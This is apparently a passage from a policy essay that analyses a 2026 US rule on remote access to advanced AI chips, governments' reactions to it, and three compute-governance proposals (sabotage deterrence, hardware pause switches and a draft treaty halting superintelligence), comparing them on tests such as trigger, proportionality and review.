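According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just left his job as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of sending Nvidia chips to China. Lawyers had expected a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content.

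### How other governments responded

Singapore's government answered that it doesn't condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. It is studying the rule and wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026) in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests.

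Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that they should comply with the US rules on AI chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 1 December he told parliament that his officials couldn't enforce the rules properly because they didn't know who was importing the chips. He has asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

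Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that he would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He described a requirement that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, whereas the rule's summary says it covers chips going into Malaysian data centres. He may have had a separate negotiation in mind. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes his reason for accepting: "we have no other choice if we want to advance" the country's chip and electronics industries.

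Brazil's government is assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip sales, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it has been encouraging. He points out that Washington will use its own security criteria to decide which sales go ahead, though the rule isn't a general embargo.

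China, the main target, objected more strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

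### Whether the rule can borrow an argument about survival

The bureau defends the rule on grounds of American national security and foreign policy. It fears that rivals will use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, to spy, to launch cyberattacks, to steal algorithms and to spread disinformation. It doesn't list AI escaping human control. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave another aim in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

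A defender could reply that the rule may still make humanity safer, whatever its official purpose. A good reason can sometimes justify something that a person did for a bad one. Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's window out of spite, and the fresh air saves her from a gas leak that nobody had noticed. She has reason to be glad. But it would be foolish to let him keep breaking windows, because he doesn't choose houses based on whether they have gas leaks.

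Officials' reasons also matter under a licensing system, because they affect who gets chips. An official trying to protect America's lead might refuse a careful foreign developer because it is a strong competitor, and would have no reason to stop a reckless American one. The emergency argument supports only the refusals that an official concerned about everyone's survival would also make. Those probably include some refusals that protect America's lead. A biological weapon developed with AI could kill Brazilians as well as Americans, so both aims support keeping chips from a developer with no safeguards against that. But the argument can't support a refusal that only protects a lead, or an exemption for every company based in the United States.

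In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the United States also suspended a related control, the rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries that had threatened Nexperia. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. A government that thought a control was needed to prevent human extinction would hardly suspend it to settle a trade dispute. But this is weak evidence about the new rule, because the suspended one covers many goods besides AI chips.

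### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more explicit about catastrophe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Californian nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

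*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival use a superintelligent AI system to dominate it, or risk letting the rival lose control of one. A threatened state would sabotage the project first. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling systems, and eventually bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying for dominance. To reduce the risk of war, the paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

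The paper also proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, so that terrorists and rogue states can't get the chips. It suggests building in security features, such as a way to check a chip's location.

The sabotage doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, because a state that refused to limit its AI projects would face attacks on them. China could also sabotage American companies' data centres, so the proposal is less one-sided than the November rule. But only states that are good at spying and sabotage can deter anyone. Brazil would have little influence over whether a great power built superintelligence or two great powers went to war over it, though it would bear some of the risk in either case.

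### A pause button in the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off their computing power. It would combine rules such as export controls, limits on chip production and licences with tools for tracking chips, components and users. It would also put controls into the hardware, including caps on how much computing a chip can do and offline licensing.

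Under offline licensing, each chip typically counts its own operations. When it has used up its allowance, it slows down or stops until it receives a new code, which only a regulator can issue. The chip checks the code itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection. To pause AI development, the regulator would stop issuing codes for large clusters, but it could keep issuing them for a hospital's scanners.

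The system is meant to be global, but it would also reach countries that never joined. If every factory that could make advanced chips built the lock into them, an Indonesian company would have to accept the lock or do without new chips. Older chips would have no lock, and China could make its own chips without one.

This makes whoever issues the codes extremely powerful. A government that held the only signing key could switch off another country's chips without using military force. One remedy is to split the key among several governments so that none could issue or withhold the codes alone. Suppose ten governments held parts of the key and a code needed seven of them. Any four could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a code needed only four, seven would have to refuse. Requiring more signatures makes it easier to stop dangerous training, but also easier to cut off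 ordinary users.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the three proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller runs, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could watch. People could keep using today's AI systems.

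The 16-chip limit is easier to understand as a way to stop secret training, though it seems very low given that a small company can afford that many chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A data centre just below the threshold in the November rule could do so in under six weeks.

Joining would be voluntary, but members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused. If a country inside or outside the coalition seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally force against its facilities. The draft's supporters accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

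### Four controls and six tests

The table compares the November rule with the three proposals. The last three columns name them by their lead authors.

| Test | US rule | Hendrycks and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear for data centres, vague for the five countries | Vague: a rival's bid for dominance | Clear if governments fix computing limits first | Clear: fixed limits on training and clusters |
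| Last resort | Doubtful: neighbours wanted help with enforcement | Partly met: milder sabotage first, but no duty to offer terms | Possible: tracking could come before a halt | Mostly met: agreement and sanctions before force |
| Proportionality | Better for data centres than for the five countries | Good for tracking chips, poor for bombing | Depends on the cap and on who can lift it | Heavy, but it binds the leading AI powers too |
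| Expiry | No end date in the summary | None | Reversed: the user's permission runs out | No fixed date: lasts until AI can advance safely |
| Review | Public comments, but no outside judge | Only rivals' own intelligence | Checks users more than regulators | Checks compliance more than the need for a halt |
| Voice for the excluded | They can comment and lobby | Almost none without the means to sabotage | Depends on who holds the keys | They can join, but pay heavily for refusing |

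**Trigger.** Anyone can calculate whether a data centre is over 12 million units, but the summary gives no smuggling rate that would put a country on the list of five, or lower rate that would take it off. The bureau could answer that evidence of smuggling is often secret, and that naming five countries is more precise than restricting 120. It could still publish a standard, such as the share of traced chips that go missing, without naming its informants. Sabotage has the vaguest trigger because each state would decide for itself when a rival was trying to dominate it. Defenders can say that rivals already make such judgments, and that discussing them openly makes mistakes less likely. The draft agreement's numbers are clear but may not stay adequate. If better algorithms let developers do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, a limit of 10²⁴ would allow what once took 10²⁵.

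**Last resort.** The November rule contains evidence that a less restrictive measure might work. Reporting is enough for an American company's data centre in Malaysia, so reporting and audits might also be enough for a Malaysian company's. Malaysia had to ask for the importers' names after the rule was in force, and Singapore says that its requests for help got little response. Defenders can reply that a licence is milder than a ban, and that American courts can punish an American company that lies in its reports but may be unable to reach a Malaysian one. This difference in enforcement justifies asking the Malaysian company for more, such as surprise inspections or a deposit that it would lose if its chips disappeared, but the company should have a chance to qualify.

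Putting the rules into effect before anyone could comment is easier to defend for the five-country licences than for the data-centre rules. Two months' warning would have let smugglers buy all the chips they could. But the bureau gave data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, so it could have taken comments before applying the rules to at least those data centres.

**Proportionality.** The data-centre rule does less harm to ordinary business because it covers only large amounts of computing power and exempts recommender systems. The five-country licence is harder to defend because it can delay a weather agency's supercomputer to stop an unrelated smuggler. Defenders could say that honest buyers will get their licences, and the burden will be small if officials approve them within a few weeks. Published figures on waiting times and refusals would show whether that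 happens.

The draft agreement would do much more harm, since it would stop useful research along with dangerous research. Its defenders can argue that a milder limit would be no use against a danger that could kill everyone, and that the agreement restrains the companies most likely to cause the disaster, whereas the November rule does not. Restraining those companies makes the burden fairer, but it may still be too great. Bombing a data centre is the hardest measure to call proportionate, because the attacker can't be sure that the fighting will stop there. Unlike a health ministry waiting for chips, a state that knowingly trains a forbidden system is not a harmless bystander. But it may honestly believe that its system is safe, and it never promised to stop.

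**Expiry.** None of the four has a fixed end date. Defenders of the draft agreement have a good reason for this, because if everyone knew the ban would end in 2032, developers could stockpile chips until then and start racing immediately. But only the limits on training need to continue. The power to punish countries outside the agreement could lapse unless members renewed it, so members would have to reconsider whether those countries were really dangerous. Under offline licensing, users' permissions expire but the regulator's power does not, so all the licensed chips would stop working if the regulator did nothing. Chips could instead be designed to unlock permanently unless the key-holders renewed the whole scheme every few years. That would be much safer for users, but a determined developer could wait for the deadline.

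**Review.** Hardware controls and inspections are good for detecting whether a company has broken a limit, but much less useful for judging whether the limit was justified or whether a regulator has abused it. If the draft agreement's inspectors found a Brazilian laboratory with 40 unregistered chips, they would know that it had broken the rules, but a separate panel would have to examine whether those chips threatened anyone. The November rule instead allows comments, which can matter, since protests helped stop the Diffusion Rule. But the bureau decides which comments to accept, and American law largely shields its licensing decisions from the courts. Defenders can object that outside reviewers might leak intelligence about smugglers, though choosing reviewers with security clearance would reduce that risk. Sabotage is even harder to review, because a state that announced its evidence beforehand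 would warn its target.

The draft agreement gives outsiders more of a voice than the November rule does, because they can join it. But they would lose access to chips if they refused, and Anwar's words about having no other choice show that this kind of pressure is real. Defenders can answer that any agreement must penalize refusal, because otherwise dangerous developers will move to the countries that stay out. That justifies inspecting a country that stays out, and keeping large clusters from it if it won't allow inspections, but not denying its hospitals 30 chips for their scanners. The agreement could let a country decline membership, accept inspections and keep buying chips for such uses.
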